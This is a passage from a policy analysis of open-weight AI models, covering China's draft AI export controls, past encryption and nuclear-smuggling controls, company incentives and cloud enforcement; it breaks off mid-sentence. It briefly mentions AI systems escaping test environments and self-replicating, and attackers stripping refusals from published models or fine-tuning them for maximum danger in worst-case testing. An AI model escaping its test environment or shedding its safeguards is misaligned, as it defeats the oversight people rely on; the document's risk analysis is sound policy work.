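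Filters also make mistakes, and a large model may learn a lot from a few documents that slip through. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tried to confine what a model learns about a chosen subject to a particular set of weights, which the developer deletes after training. Restoring the deleted knowledge took seven times as many training steps as restoring knowledge removed by a standard "unlearning" method. They tested this on very small models, with Wikipedia biology articles standing in for dangerous material.

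These methods suit biology much better than cyberattack. Dangerous biology depends partly on specialised facts about a limited number of pathogens and techniques, and a developer can leave these out without ruining the model for most customers, though it would be less useful to some vaccine researchers. There is no similar body of text to remove for computer security, because finding a flaw in a program takes the same understanding of code as writing and repairing one. A developer could remove tutorials on hacking, but a model that was good enough at programming could probably find flaws without them. Removing the programming ability too would destroy most of the model's commercial value.

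So filtering is least useful against the dangers that AISI's tests have shown to be real, and helps most where the evidence of danger is weakest. It is still worth doing for biology, because it costs little and a mistake there could be very bad. But a developer has to do it before training, so it can't help with Kimi K3 or any other model that people already have.

### China's draft export controls

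The Chinese government is considering rules that could affect the successors of K3. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of which concern AI, to the catalogue of those that Chinese companies may not export or may export only with a licence. According to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026), the ministries would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17.

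Companies would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights and source code, if the model met any one of three conditions:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, another word for weights;
- it ranks among the world's top ten on some measure of ability or use.

The first condition uses the same compute threshold as President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's AI law. It currently affects nobody in China. ChinaTalk reports that, as of 20 October, the largest training runs for Chinese models had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

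The second condition catches models that the first misses. Many Chinese developers save computing power with a design called a *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only a small part of the model. A common rule of thumb puts the number of training operations at six times the weights in use for each token, multiplied by the number of tokens. One of Alibaba's Qwen models has 2.4 trillion weights, of which its name indicates that 95 billion are in use at a time. If Alibaba had trained it on 30 trillion tokens, the total would be

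6 × (95 × 10⁹) × (30 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁵

Alibaba would need to train the model on about 175 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, but the model exceeds the size threshold of two trillion parameters. ChinaTalk notes that developers could respond by building models just under that size, though this may not last, since Alibaba said in September that it plans models of five to ten trillion parameters.

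The third condition is the vaguest. The ministries don't name a ranking body, and they list general ability, specialised skills, volume of use, safety and training efficiency among the measures that might count. A cheap and popular model could qualify without being especially capable. Four days after the announcement, DeepSeek published DeepInfer, software that makes models run faster. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, thinks DeepInfer might need a licence even though it isn't a model, because it supports a model that was first on a list of the most used.

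### Bans, exemptions and automatic licences

One proposed ban covers AI that generates malicious code and evades detection well enough to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Colville's summary also lists escaping from test environments and self-replication. Other bans cover models trained on "core data" (the most sensitive class in Chinese law), advanced agents for use in places such as military or government networks, and certain very accurate systems for detecting faked content. Outside AI, the ministries would ban the export of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026). AI that finds software flaws would need only a licence, presumably because defenders use it too.

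The ban on malicious code comes closest to containing a dangerous capability, but it is unclear how it would apply to a general-purpose model. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 as a commercial product, and Fasano and colleagues found that it can produce complete attacks. If the ban covered a capable successor, Z.ai couldn't publish that model at all, but if it covered only purpose-built attack tools, it would miss most of the danger.

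Two provisions favour open weights. The controls in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), an announcement by China's commerce ministry, don't apply to AI technology already in the public domain, for instance through open release or an academic paper, so K3 is exempt. A company that wants to publish the weights of a restricted model could also get an "automatic" licence. According to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*, the ministry's spokesperson said that such exports could go ahead upon registration.

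The treatment of a restricted model would depend on how it leaves the country.

| What the Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an app, website or programming interface | No licence needed |
| Supplies a small version that runs on the customer's own device | No licence needed |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model in its own data centre abroad | Automatic licence possible |
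| Installs the model on someone else's servers abroad | Ordinary licence |

China's ministries would regulate the transfer of weights and leave hosted access alone. The American government did nearly the reverse in June, when it restricted foreigners' use of two hosted models whose weights never left Anthropic's control. On the narrow question of what counts as an export, the Chinese approach makes more sense, because access to a model's answers gives a user much less than a copy of its weights.

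The draft is poorly designed if the aim is to keep dangerous models from criminals. A company would have to apply for an ordinary licence to install its model in one foreign bank, but would automatically get a licence to give the same model to everyone in the world. The ministry says it is worried about "non-state actors" who might misuse AI, but the details look more like an attempt to protect Chinese companies' secrets and find out what is leaving the country. ChinaTalk sees the controls on large models mainly as a way to protect intellectual property, though Xi Jinping treats that as part of national security.

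Much depends on what "automatic" means in practice. China has issued automatic licences for goods since 2004, and Colville says they usually take ten working days, but no such procedure exists yet for technology. Colville expects most open releases to continue and sees monitoring as the licences' main purpose. But the ministries could later use the procedure to delay or block the best open models. China's controls on rare earths hurt foreign buyers partly because officials were slow to process ordinary licences.

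### Where the draft stood in December

Comments closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, still described the controls as a proposal, and the ministries do not seem to have announced a final version by then.

One part took effect immediately, and since 16 October Chinese companies have had to register any listed technology before exporting it. According to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*, a state media account reported six days later that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing. This suggests registration is quick, at least for leading companies while the government wants to reassure people.

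The wait for a final rule may also speed up publication, as ChinaTalk points out. A developer with a model over two trillion weights has a reason to release it while the exemption for public technology is certain to cover it. Any restriction that a government announces in advance carries a similar risk. In this case, companies could spend less time on safety testing because of a rule partly meant to prevent misuse.

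### American rules on published weights

The United States has no general rule against publishing weights, and its export regulations mostly don't apply to information and software that are freely available to the public. In January 2025, the government issued a rule to control the weights of the most advanced models, using the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the rule exempted published weights. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May.

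Oddly, an American company would have needed a licence to send a leading model's weights to even one customer in many countries, but not to post them for the whole world to download. China's draft has a milder form of the same oddity. The exemption follows from the usual purpose of export control, which is to keep something from particular foreigners and no longer applies once everyone has it. That reasoning works for weights that are already public, but it gives no reason to exempt the act of publishing them.

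An earlier dispute over encryption software shows why the American government has been cautious. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a program that lets ordinary people encrypt their messages, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. The government classed strong encryption as a munition and investigated Zimmermann for about three years before dropping the case. A publisher printed the program's source code as a book, which anyone could legally send abroad and scan. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled that encryption code was protected speech, but the court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never settled the question. By 2000 the government had relaxed most of the controls.

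A developer might make the same argument for model weights. It seems weaker there, because programmers read source code but people don't read a model's 2.8 trillion numbers. No court has decided the question. The encryption controls also failed partly because their opponents were right about the benefits of encryption, which became the basis of online banking and shopping. So the case is a good guide to how hard it is to stop a file from spreading, but not to whether stopping it would be wise.

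In July 2024 the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency concluded, in a review for President Biden, that there wasn't enough evidence to restrict open weights. It recommended that the government build up its ability to monitor the risks and act later if it had to. That was sensible at the time. The evidence on cyberattacks is much stronger now, but the government has not replaced the recommendation with a rule.

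### The argument of 2026

The American debate became heated in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, but much of it was about trade. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, in Tech Policy Press, reports that some officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models were coming in retaliation for alleged distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called sanctions "on the table", and there was talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models. In October, *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, still described American sanctions as potential.

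The industry's letter opposing a ban on open weights was a response to this. According to the legal-policy site Lawfare, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed it; the first reports counted about 70. Many of the signatories have an obvious commercial interest. Nvidia sells chips for running open models, and Microsoft rents out computers to run them on.

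The trade dispute is a bad basis for a policy on dangerous capabilities. Sanctions for distillation could treat a developer that made a harmless product by copying an American model more harshly than one that made a dangerous product without copying anyone. They also wouldn't remove existing copies of K3 from American hard drives, though they might well stop American cloud companies from offering it.

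Some opponents of open weights make an economic argument instead. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in better ones. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, from the law and economics think tank ICLE, replies that if customers will pay for the best models, free ones are little threat to them, and if customers won't pay, the best models cost too much. That seems right, but it has little to do with safety, since someone worried about dangerous capabilities might welcome a slowdown in investment.

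### How much danger does publication add?

The best safety argument for open weights is that publishing one more model changes very little. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines *marginal risk* as the harm that people could do with a model but could not already do with a search engine, a textbook or an older model. The paper reviews research on several kinds of misuse and finds that most of it is too thin to establish how large the marginal risk is. A government that restricts publication without such evidence may give up real benefits and gain no safety in return.

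OpenAI produced evidence of this kind before publishing its gpt-oss models in August 2025. For *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology, where it had web access, and in cyberattack. It still did worse than o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. Compared with existing open models, it might have added slightly to what people could do in biology. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it rightly tested the model as an attacker could modify it.

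I would not rely on that result for the models of late 2026, and the argument has a more general flaw. If each release is acceptable as long as it is only a little more dangerous than the last, a series of releases that each look harmless can add up to a large increase in risk. Ten releases that each raise an attacker's chances by 10% together multiply them by about 2.6. A government could avoid this by comparing new models with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do in 2024, as well as with last month's models.

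The fair comparison for an open model is with what a criminal can get out of a hosted model in practice, because an attacker can strip the safeguards only from the open one. Companies often point out that a hosted model can already do whatever their open one does, but this ignores the hosted model's safeguards. For cyberattacks, the difference between what a criminal can get from each is probably significant, at least in the few months before other open models catch up. For biology, the trial by Hong and colleagues gives some reason to think the difference was small in 2025.

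### Defenders, poorer countries and other suppliers

Open weights also help people who protect computer systems. ICLE wants a mix of open and proprietary models so that defensive tools can spread widely, and recommends abandoning export controls that don't work. A hospital or small software company may be unable to send its private code to an outside service, or to have a hosted model examine an attack without triggering its safeguards. Hugging Face's staff had that problem while responding to a break-in.

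Developers that host their models can offer defenders special access, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5. This gives some defenders a head start, which nobody would get if the weights were published, but most defenders have to wait. Special access is therefore a better argument for delaying publication than for never publishing.

Poorer countries would lose the most from a permanent ban on open-weight release. According to a Just Security article on American and Chinese technological power, most governments, universities and small companies will never be able to train a leading model, and many can't afford to depend on expensive foreign services. With open weights, they can adapt a model to their own languages and laws. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes the same dependence on open models in India, where businesses that use DeepSeek's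 and Alibaba's models now face uncertainty about future releases. O'Brien and colleagues, who are trying to make open models safer, also value them because outsiders can study them and because they keep power from concentrating in a few companies.

Most of these benefits don't depend on having the newest model. A university translating legal documents into Tamil would do nearly as well with a model that is six months old, or with one trained without virology data. The benefits are therefore a strong reason to oppose a general ban, but a weak reason to oppose filtering or a short delay. The argument against delay is somewhat stronger when the concern is concentration of power, because a company that always has a six-month lead has an advantage over everyone who is waiting.

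The same Just Security article argues, much as Hedlin does, that an American ban would backfire because users would switch to Chinese models. The ban would not slow China, and it would give China more influence over the software that other countries build on. The gain in safety could also be small. If an American developer waits six months and a Chinese developer releases an equivalent model after two, the world gains two months of safety and the American developer loses its customers.

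This would change if China also held models back. Its draft controls would make that administratively possible for the first time, although the ministries have promised to do the opposite. The two governments could agree to briefly delay the release of models above a certain level of cyberattack ability, and each could check the other's published models without an inspection. Such an agreement is easier to imagine than a ban because companies could still publish their models eventually. But a developer in a third country could publish first, and there are few months left to negotiate.

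Export controls are a clumsy way to limit the spread of open-weight models. If American developers had to verify that every person who downloads a model is allowed to have it, the model would no longer be open in any useful sense. Another article in Just Security makes this point, adds that the controls would do little about misuse by Americans, and recommends judging models one by one. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, is more hopeful, but only about controls applied at the right stage. The obvious stage is just before a model is published.

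### Duties before publication

Tech Policy Press agrees that a ban would be "a terrible idea" but says the industry's campaign went too far. Rejecting a ban doesn't justify exempting open models from the duties that apply to other models. Their ordinary use carries foreseeable risks, which developers should have to reduce to an acceptable level whether or not they publish the weights. Özcan and colleagues also want a path between fully open and fully closed release.

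A developer that hosts a dangerous model can fix a weak safeguard after release, but one that publishes the weights can't fix the copies people have already downloaded. It therefore has to test the model before release and assume that users will remove the refusals. If the danger is biological, the developer can filter the training data for its next model. Filtering won't help much if the danger is cyberattacks, so the realistic choices are to delay publishing the weights while defenders prepare, or to offer that version only as a hosted service.

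There are good objections to this as well. A university or a small company may not be able to afford testing. A high enough threshold would spare them, but only for a few years, because training costs fall so quickly. The tests could also miss something, and a cautious agency might refuse too much. I think these drawbacks are worth accepting for the handful of models near the top, but not for the thousands below them.

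China's registration requirement is the closest thing to such a duty now in force, because developers of the largest models must tell an official before they publish. The ministry asks for the names of the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. ChinaTalk adds that the form has a field for the circumstances of exports made without a contract, which may be meant for open releases. Neither account mentions a question about what the model can do.

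## Private actors as suppliers, holders and enforcers

South Africa's president could close the country's enrichment plant because the state owned it. Private companies own most AI models and data centres and have most of the expertise, which affects every condition that mattered in the weapons cases.

Companies seek customers and revenue, so a promise of military protection won't persuade one to give up a product. A company's own government has considerable leverage over it, but a foreign government usually has to act through an intermediary. Intervening in time is also harder, because a few executives can decide to publish a model without parliamentary approval. Verification depends on the company too, since it keeps the records of who used a hosted model and for what.

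### The Khan network

In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's uranium enrichment programme, built a network of suppliers to buy centrifuge parts for Pakistan and get them past other countries' export controls. Albright and Hinderstein's *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* describes how he and his associates later used the network to sell. Iran became their first major customer in 1987, and North Korea followed in the 1990s. Khan also made Iraq an offer in 1990, but Iraqi officials suspected an American sting and asked for a sample first.

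Libya, the network's largest customer, ordered 10,000 centrifuges. Each has about 100 different components, so the network needed roughly a million parts. It divided the work among ordinary engineering firms. A Malaysian factory called SCOPE made aluminium parts, about 15% of the total, and its owners seem not to have known what the parts were for. Turkish workshops assembled motors and power supplies. Tradefin, a South African company, built the equipment that feeds uranium gas into the centrifuges and draws it out. Workshops sent their parts to Dubai under false papers, and the network repackaged them there for Libya. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) lists 13 countries where firms or middlemen were involved.

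Export officials in any one country saw only a small, fairly innocent-looking part of the network's activity. Some suppliers worked in member countries of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose controls the network had learned to evade.

Spies broke up the network. American intelligence had at least partly penetrated it by 2000, and the CIA later got inside the Malaysian factory, according to Sanger and Bonner in The New York Times. Satellites followed five containers of parts to Dubai, where someone relabelled them "used machinery" and moved them to a German-owned ship, the *BBC China*. On 4 October 2003 the ship made an unscheduled stop at Taranto in southern Italy, where American and Italian officials removed the containers. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux* (2023) notes that the seizure also gave Western governments evidence they could use without exposing their informants.

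Libya's disclosures then exposed many of the suppliers. In early 2004 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told Pakistan's president that Washington would go public within weeks, and Pakistan detained Khan. He confessed on television, but many Pakistanis considered him a hero, so the government pardoned him, confined him to his house and let no foreigner question him. Prosecutions elsewhere were slow, partly because some prosecutors did not know what investigators abroad had learned about citizens of the prosecutors' own countries. The United States imposed sanctions on Khan, 12 associates and three companies only in January 2009. Pakistan lifted its restrictions on him soon afterwards, and by then he had withdrawn his confession, the Arms Control Association reported.

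Much had already spread. Iran got centrifuge drawings, then about 500 used centrifuges in the mid-1990s. Together, those centrifuges could have enriched only about a quarter of a bomb's worth of uranium a year. The drawings probably mattered more, since Iran has gone on to develop at least ten models of its own. North Korea received around two dozen centrifuges in about 2000. A decade later, an American visitor saw a plant there that appeared to have 2,000 running.

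Researchers disagree about how much of this depended on Khan. Albright and Hinderstein think that without him, Iran probably could not have learned to enrich uranium with centrifuges. RUSI cites researchers who doubt that a determined state needs such a supplier, and points out that some of his goods were so poor he had to send replacements. Libya's experience supports the doubters. The country never received the rotors, the fast-spinning parts that are among the hardest to make, and Tradefin tried to make them but failed.

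The network also sold information, which was harder to recover than the centrifuges. Libya got instructions for building a warhead. In 2004 Swiss investigators seized more than 1,000 megabytes of encrypted files from the Tinners, a Swiss family involved in the network, and found designs for smaller and more advanced weapons. According to HeraldNet's *Smugglers had design for advanced warhead, report says*, the Swiss authorities destroyed nuclear design material in November 2007 while the IAEA watched. But Albright (2008), in *Swiss Smugglers Had Advanced Nuclear Weapons Designs*, doubted that the family had kept the designs only on the seized computers. The IAEA was troubled that so much of the network's material, including weapon designs, existed in electronic form.

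The US State Department's *Designation of A.Q. Khan and Associates for Proliferation Activities* (2009) said the American government believed that Khan's network had stopped operating but had "irrevocably changed the proliferation landscape". Governments had closed the business and removed Libya's hardware, but nobody could show that they had all the files. A stolen AI model is only a file, so containing it would depend on accounting for every copy, without any hardware to remove.

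Employees who leave a firm also take their knowledge with them. Gotthard Lerch, whom Switzerland arrested in 2004 over parts for Libya, had worked until the early 1980s for Leybold Heraeus, a German company that supplied several secret nuclear programmes. Leybold's reforms in the early 1990s did not affect what its former employees knew.

### How the encryption controls gave way

Few people objected when governments pursued Khan's partners, who were mostly smugglers. By contrast, the American companies that opposed encryption controls were respectable businesses, and their customers wanted encryption.

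Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, a long secret number, can read it. The American government restricted exports of this software because its intelligence agencies wanted to keep reading foreign messages. An exporter needed a licence that named the customer, which was unworkable for software sold through shops and resellers. From 1992 a company could get quick approval if its software used keys of no more than 40 bits. An ordinary computer of the time could find such a key in about a month by trying every possibility. Each extra bit doubles the work, so the same computer would have needed about 5,500 years to find a 56-bit key.

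No American law limited encryption at home, but the export rules weakened it there anyway. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, explain that a typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad and that selling two versions of a product was expensive. Many companies therefore gave Americans the weaker protection too. (Diffie is one of the inventors of modern encryption, and both he and Landau worked for a computer company, so they were hardly neutral.)

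MIT Press created an especially awkward problem for the government by printing PGP's source code as a book, in a typeface that a scanner could read easily. Officials did not challenge the book.

The courts gave encryption code only limited protection as speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, won the 1999 appeal ruling that the court later withdrew. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, also sued. Chief Judge Martin recounts that the trial court had found encryption code not expressive enough to count as protected speech. His appeals court disagreed in April 2000, holding in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But the court also said that judges should consider what the code can do, and that a restriction may stand if, among other things, it serves an important government interest. *Encryption Source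 Code* (2000), a law journal article, records that the court sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether Junger should win. A court could therefore uphold controls on model weights because of the danger they pose, even if it treated the weights as protected speech.

Industry pressure probably mattered more. Companies complained that foreign competitors were selling what they could not, and several congressional committees approved bills to loosen the controls. Vermeer also credits a 1996 report by the National Academies, which concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* describes how the government gradually relaxed the controls.

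| Date | What companies could export |
|---|---|
| 1996 | 56-bit encryption, if they promised to build a way to recover keys within two years |
| 1998 | 56-bit encryption to nearly every country without that promise, and stronger products to insurers, health services and some others |
| January 2000 | Encryption of any strength to nearly all private customers, after one technical review, except in seven countries |

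The January 2000 rules came three months before the Junger ruling, so the ruling can't have caused them. Bernstein's case may have added to the pressure for them. The Commerce Department also widened its draft of the rules after companies and privacy groups criticised it.

Vermeer thinks the controls very likely slowed the worldwide spread of strong encryption, although motivated users could still get it. The slower spread was quite useful to the intelligence agencies because, as Diffie and Landau point out, when only a few people encrypt their messages, the encryption itself shows which messages are worth recording.

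A similar result would be nearly worthless for dangerous AI models, because the few motivated users are the ones who matter. The encryption controls also did lasting damage. Engineers had built deliberately weak "export-grade" options into technical standards, and in 2023 researchers were still finding related security holes in radios that emergency services use.

### The arithmetic of shared restraint

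Both cases involved many companies, and the number matters even when each one is fairly careful. Suppose *n* companies hold a dangerous capability, and each has a chance *p* every year of publishing it or losing it to a thief. If the chances are independent, the probability that none of them does so in *t* years is

(1 − *p*)ⁿᵗ

If each holder has an independent 5% chance of a release or loss each year, the probability of getting through three years without one is 63% with three holders and 21% with ten.

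| Chance per holder per year | 1 holder | 3 holders | 10 holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 91% | 74% |
| 5% | 86% | 63% | 21% |
| 10% | 73% | 39% | 4% |

For a 90% probability of three years without a failure, each of three holders would have to keep its yearly chance of failure to about 1.2%, and each of ten holders to about 0.35%. Reducing the number of holders can therefore help as much as making each one more careful, though it also concentrates power.

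The chances are not independent, because one release makes the next more likely. Once a company publishes a capable model, its rivals can study it, gain less by keeping their own private, and will attract less blame for publishing than the first company did. This doesn't change the 21% probability that nobody goes first. But if a first release raises each remaining company's yearly chance from 5% to 20%, the probability that at least one of the other nine follows within a year rises from 37% to 87%. The second release may add little harm if everyone already has a similar model, but a company that has released one model is less likely to hold back its next.

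Holders can also fail together, for instance because they all rely on the same flawed security software. If ten companies always failed at the same moment, their probability of three years without a failure would be 86%, the same as for a single holder, compared with 21% if they failed independently. But a single failure could then let thieves take ten models at once.

Restraint can spread among AI companies, just as release can, if each company believes the others will hold back. The promises these companies made in 2026 suggest that this belief is weak.

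### What moves an AI company

A company that holds back its newest model for six months could plausibly lose billions of dollars. In August 2026 Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* gave a figure that works out at about $180 million a day, though not all of that depends on the newest model. By comparison, the maximum European fine for ignoring a request to restrict or withdraw a model is 3% of turnover, or about 11 days' revenue.

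Competition gives companies another reason not to delay, as Anthropic's safety policy shows. In earlier versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with published safety plans and risk reports. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

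There is a reasonable case for the change, because if the most careful developer stops alone, less careful ones will catch up and create the danger anyway. A weaker promise that the company will keep is also worth more than a stronger one it might break. But leads in this industry are short. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated company network about a month after AISI reported that an Anthropic model had become the first to do so. If every company will pause only when it is well ahead, quite possibly no company will ever pause.

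In an earlier pledge, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised not to release models whose risks exceeded "intolerable" levels, but the pledge was weak because each company set its own levels (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, 2024).

In a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. It is encouraging that a rival followed, but the companies promised the step that was easiest for them, and slowing down still depends on other companies and governments.

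The White House accord of 29 September has the same limitation. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although President Trump called it "morally binding". The auditor may be the most useful part, because it could at least tell a board that the company is breaking its own rules.

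An audit required by state law is stronger than a voluntary one, because a company can't drop out when the audit becomes inconvenient. States have begun to regulate these developers directly. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and developers have had to register since November, according to WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026). The reliability of any audit depends heavily on who chooses and pays the auditor. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for example, approved Enron's accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. An auditor can check whether an AI company ran its tests and guarded its model weights, but no inspector can prove that a model lacks a capability.

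Liability could influence companies more than any of these promises. Zelikow and colleagues argue that if government testers found a model's catastrophic risks to be far greater than its usefulness, its maker could face claims large enough to bankrupt even the biggest companies. But the company may prefer not to know about a danger, because a test that finds one also produces evidence for a lawsuit. Zelikow and colleagues suggest publishing good testing practices that could become a *safe harbour*, meaning legal protection for companies that follow them.

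Liability works much better for hosted models than for open ones. The developer of a hosted model can check its logs for what an attacker asked and what the model answered. Someone harmed with the help of published weights would have to show which model the attacker used, even though others may have altered it, and might then have to sue a company on another continent. Unless courts or legislatures address this difference, liability could push developers towards publishing weights, whose use they can no longer monitor.

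Governments can also refuse to buy from companies with poor security. That gives them some influence over companies that want government contracts, but little over developers that give their weights away or would never win such a contract.

Executives may feel pressure from staff soonest, because experienced researchers are scarce and can find another job in a week. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a military project called Maven, and the company let the contract lapse. But employees do not always push for caution. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of its roughly 770 staff threatened to leave, and the board brought him back within days. Many of the staff had shares whose value depended on the company's success.

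In 2026 some AI company employees signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning, and is probably weaker evidence of what employees would do if their employer ignored the letter. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned that September, before his shares had vested, and warned that AI could kill everyone. One resignation is unlikely to slow a company, but a few dozen from the team that trains its models might.

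### Companies as enforcers

Governments can also ask some companies to police others. Cloud providers are the most obvious choice, even for open-weight models. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* notes that any company with servers can offer these models to customers, and that Amazon, Microsoft and smaller firms such as Together AI and Fireworks compete to do so. Many customers need these providers because large models require so much hardware. Kimi K3 takes up about 2,800 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so holding it in memory would take 20 H200 chips with 141 gigabytes each. Users can compress the model to fit on fewer chips, but this usually reduces its quality somewhat.

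A request to a handful of cloud companies could therefore remove a dangerous open model from a large part of the ordinary market. It would do less to stop criminals, who could rent servers in another country or use a smaller model. Providers would lose little profit by dropping any one model, because competition keeps their prices close to the cost of computing, but the first to drop a popular one will lose customers to the rest. Amazon and Microsoft have also invested in American developers, which might make them a little too willing to remove those developers' competitors.

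Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, can delete a model's page or require users to identify themselves before a download. But people constantly modify models and upload the results, and the site has 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone. It could search for derivatives by the ancestry that uploaders declare, though someone who wanted to keep a banned model available could leave out that information.

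Hugging Face also depends on open models for its business. In September Nvidia confirmed that it was buying the site for $12.93 billion, according to The Next Web. Nvidia profits when people run more models, so it has little reason to want many of them removed.

Companies also police one another by reporting problems they find. Amazon's finding about Claude Fable 5 led to the June suspension, and Anthropic has published evidence about the dangers of a Z.ai model and about distillation by Chinese developers. Competitors often have the skill and the motive to find flaws that nobody else is looking for, so their reports are worth taking seriously. But competitors also choose which flaws to report, and they gain if a government overreacts.

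The safest approach is for governments to treat a competitor's report as a tip, and to act only after a neutral tester such as CAISI has reproduced the finding and compared it with what other models can do. Officials' claims need similar care. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has said Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. Fable was on sale for three days in June and returned on 1 July, and Moonshot published K3 in July. Distillation could have been part of a late stage of training, but there was little time for it to produce most of K3's capabilities.

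The leading American developers have asked Congress for a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can work together against security threats, including theft and distillation. Some of this cooperation is plainly useful, such as sharing details of the accounts that distillers use. But an agreement among competitors to delay or withhold models could closely resemble a cartel restricting supply. A law would have to permit useful security cooperation without giving companies cover to keep prices high or shut out smaller developers.

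The Manhattan Institute proposes that developers publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk tests, in return for using the safe harbour. This would compensate the public for reduced competition, and could draw users away from Chinese models. It would also mean that developers cooperating to limit the spread of capabilities had to publish more models. The institute accepts that few models may be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and unlikely to give away the developers' secrets. When the risk is cyberattack, there may be no such models, because programming skill is so hard to separate from the ability to find software flaws.

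### Domestic and foreign firms

A government has far more power over its own companies than over foreign ones. It can order them to stop selling a product, search their offices, prosecute their executives and block their exports. The June suspension took only hours because Anthropic was an American company and obeyed the US government's order.

Enforcement against a foreign company depends on that company's government. In the Khan case, Pakistan's government detained Khan within weeks once it had a reason to, but it refused outsiders access to him. By early 2005, Malaysia had not let the IAEA question the man who managed his network's money. The United States could threaten to embarrass Pakistan and eventually sanction the people involved, but it could not make another country's police act.

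Washington is in a similar position with Moonshot. It could impose sanctions, restrict the company's access to chips and tell American cloud providers not to offer K3. These measures would hurt Moonshot's business but wouldn't give Washington control over its next release. China's government could order the company not to release a model, and it already requires developers of the largest models to register before release. If the United States wants a Chinese developer to hold back a dangerous model, an agreement with Beijing is likely to achieve more than pressure on the developer.

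Domestic companies also have some influence over their own government. They employ its voters, pay taxes and lobby, and their arguments helped to end the encryption controls. AI companies may prove harder to resist because the government increasingly relies on their models for defence. Foreign companies have fewer allies in the legislature, so penalising them carries little political risk. This tempts governments to be toughest on foreign companies, even though they have the least control over them. In 2026 the American government asked leading domestic developers for a voluntary promise while its officials talked of sanctions on Chinese ones. The June suspension was stricter, but it ended within three weeks.

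## Limiting the harm after weights are public

Even when thousands of people have a dangerous model, governments can try to limit the damage they do with it. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) divide misuse into stages, which they call the *misuse chain*. An attacker first gathers the capabilities an attack needs, including the model and non-AI resources such as chemicals. The attacker then carries out the attack, people are harmed, and the police and others respond.

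Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer filter answers or close accounts, but there are still other ways to limit harm. Making a virus still requires DNA, and running a very large model requires a lot of hardware. Software companies can still repair flaws before attackers use them. Responding to an attack becomes harder because the developer has no log of what the attacker asked, although a DNA supplier or cloud company may have records.

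### When restricting the capability is worth it

Anderljung and Hazell usually prefer to act late in the chain, when more is known about what someone is doing. A question about how to break into a network could come from a criminal or from the person defending it, and a developer often can't tell which. They think restricting the capability itself makes the most sense when later measures don't work well enough, the potential harm is large, and the restriction has little effect on legitimate uses.

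They express the trade-off as a product of four ratios:

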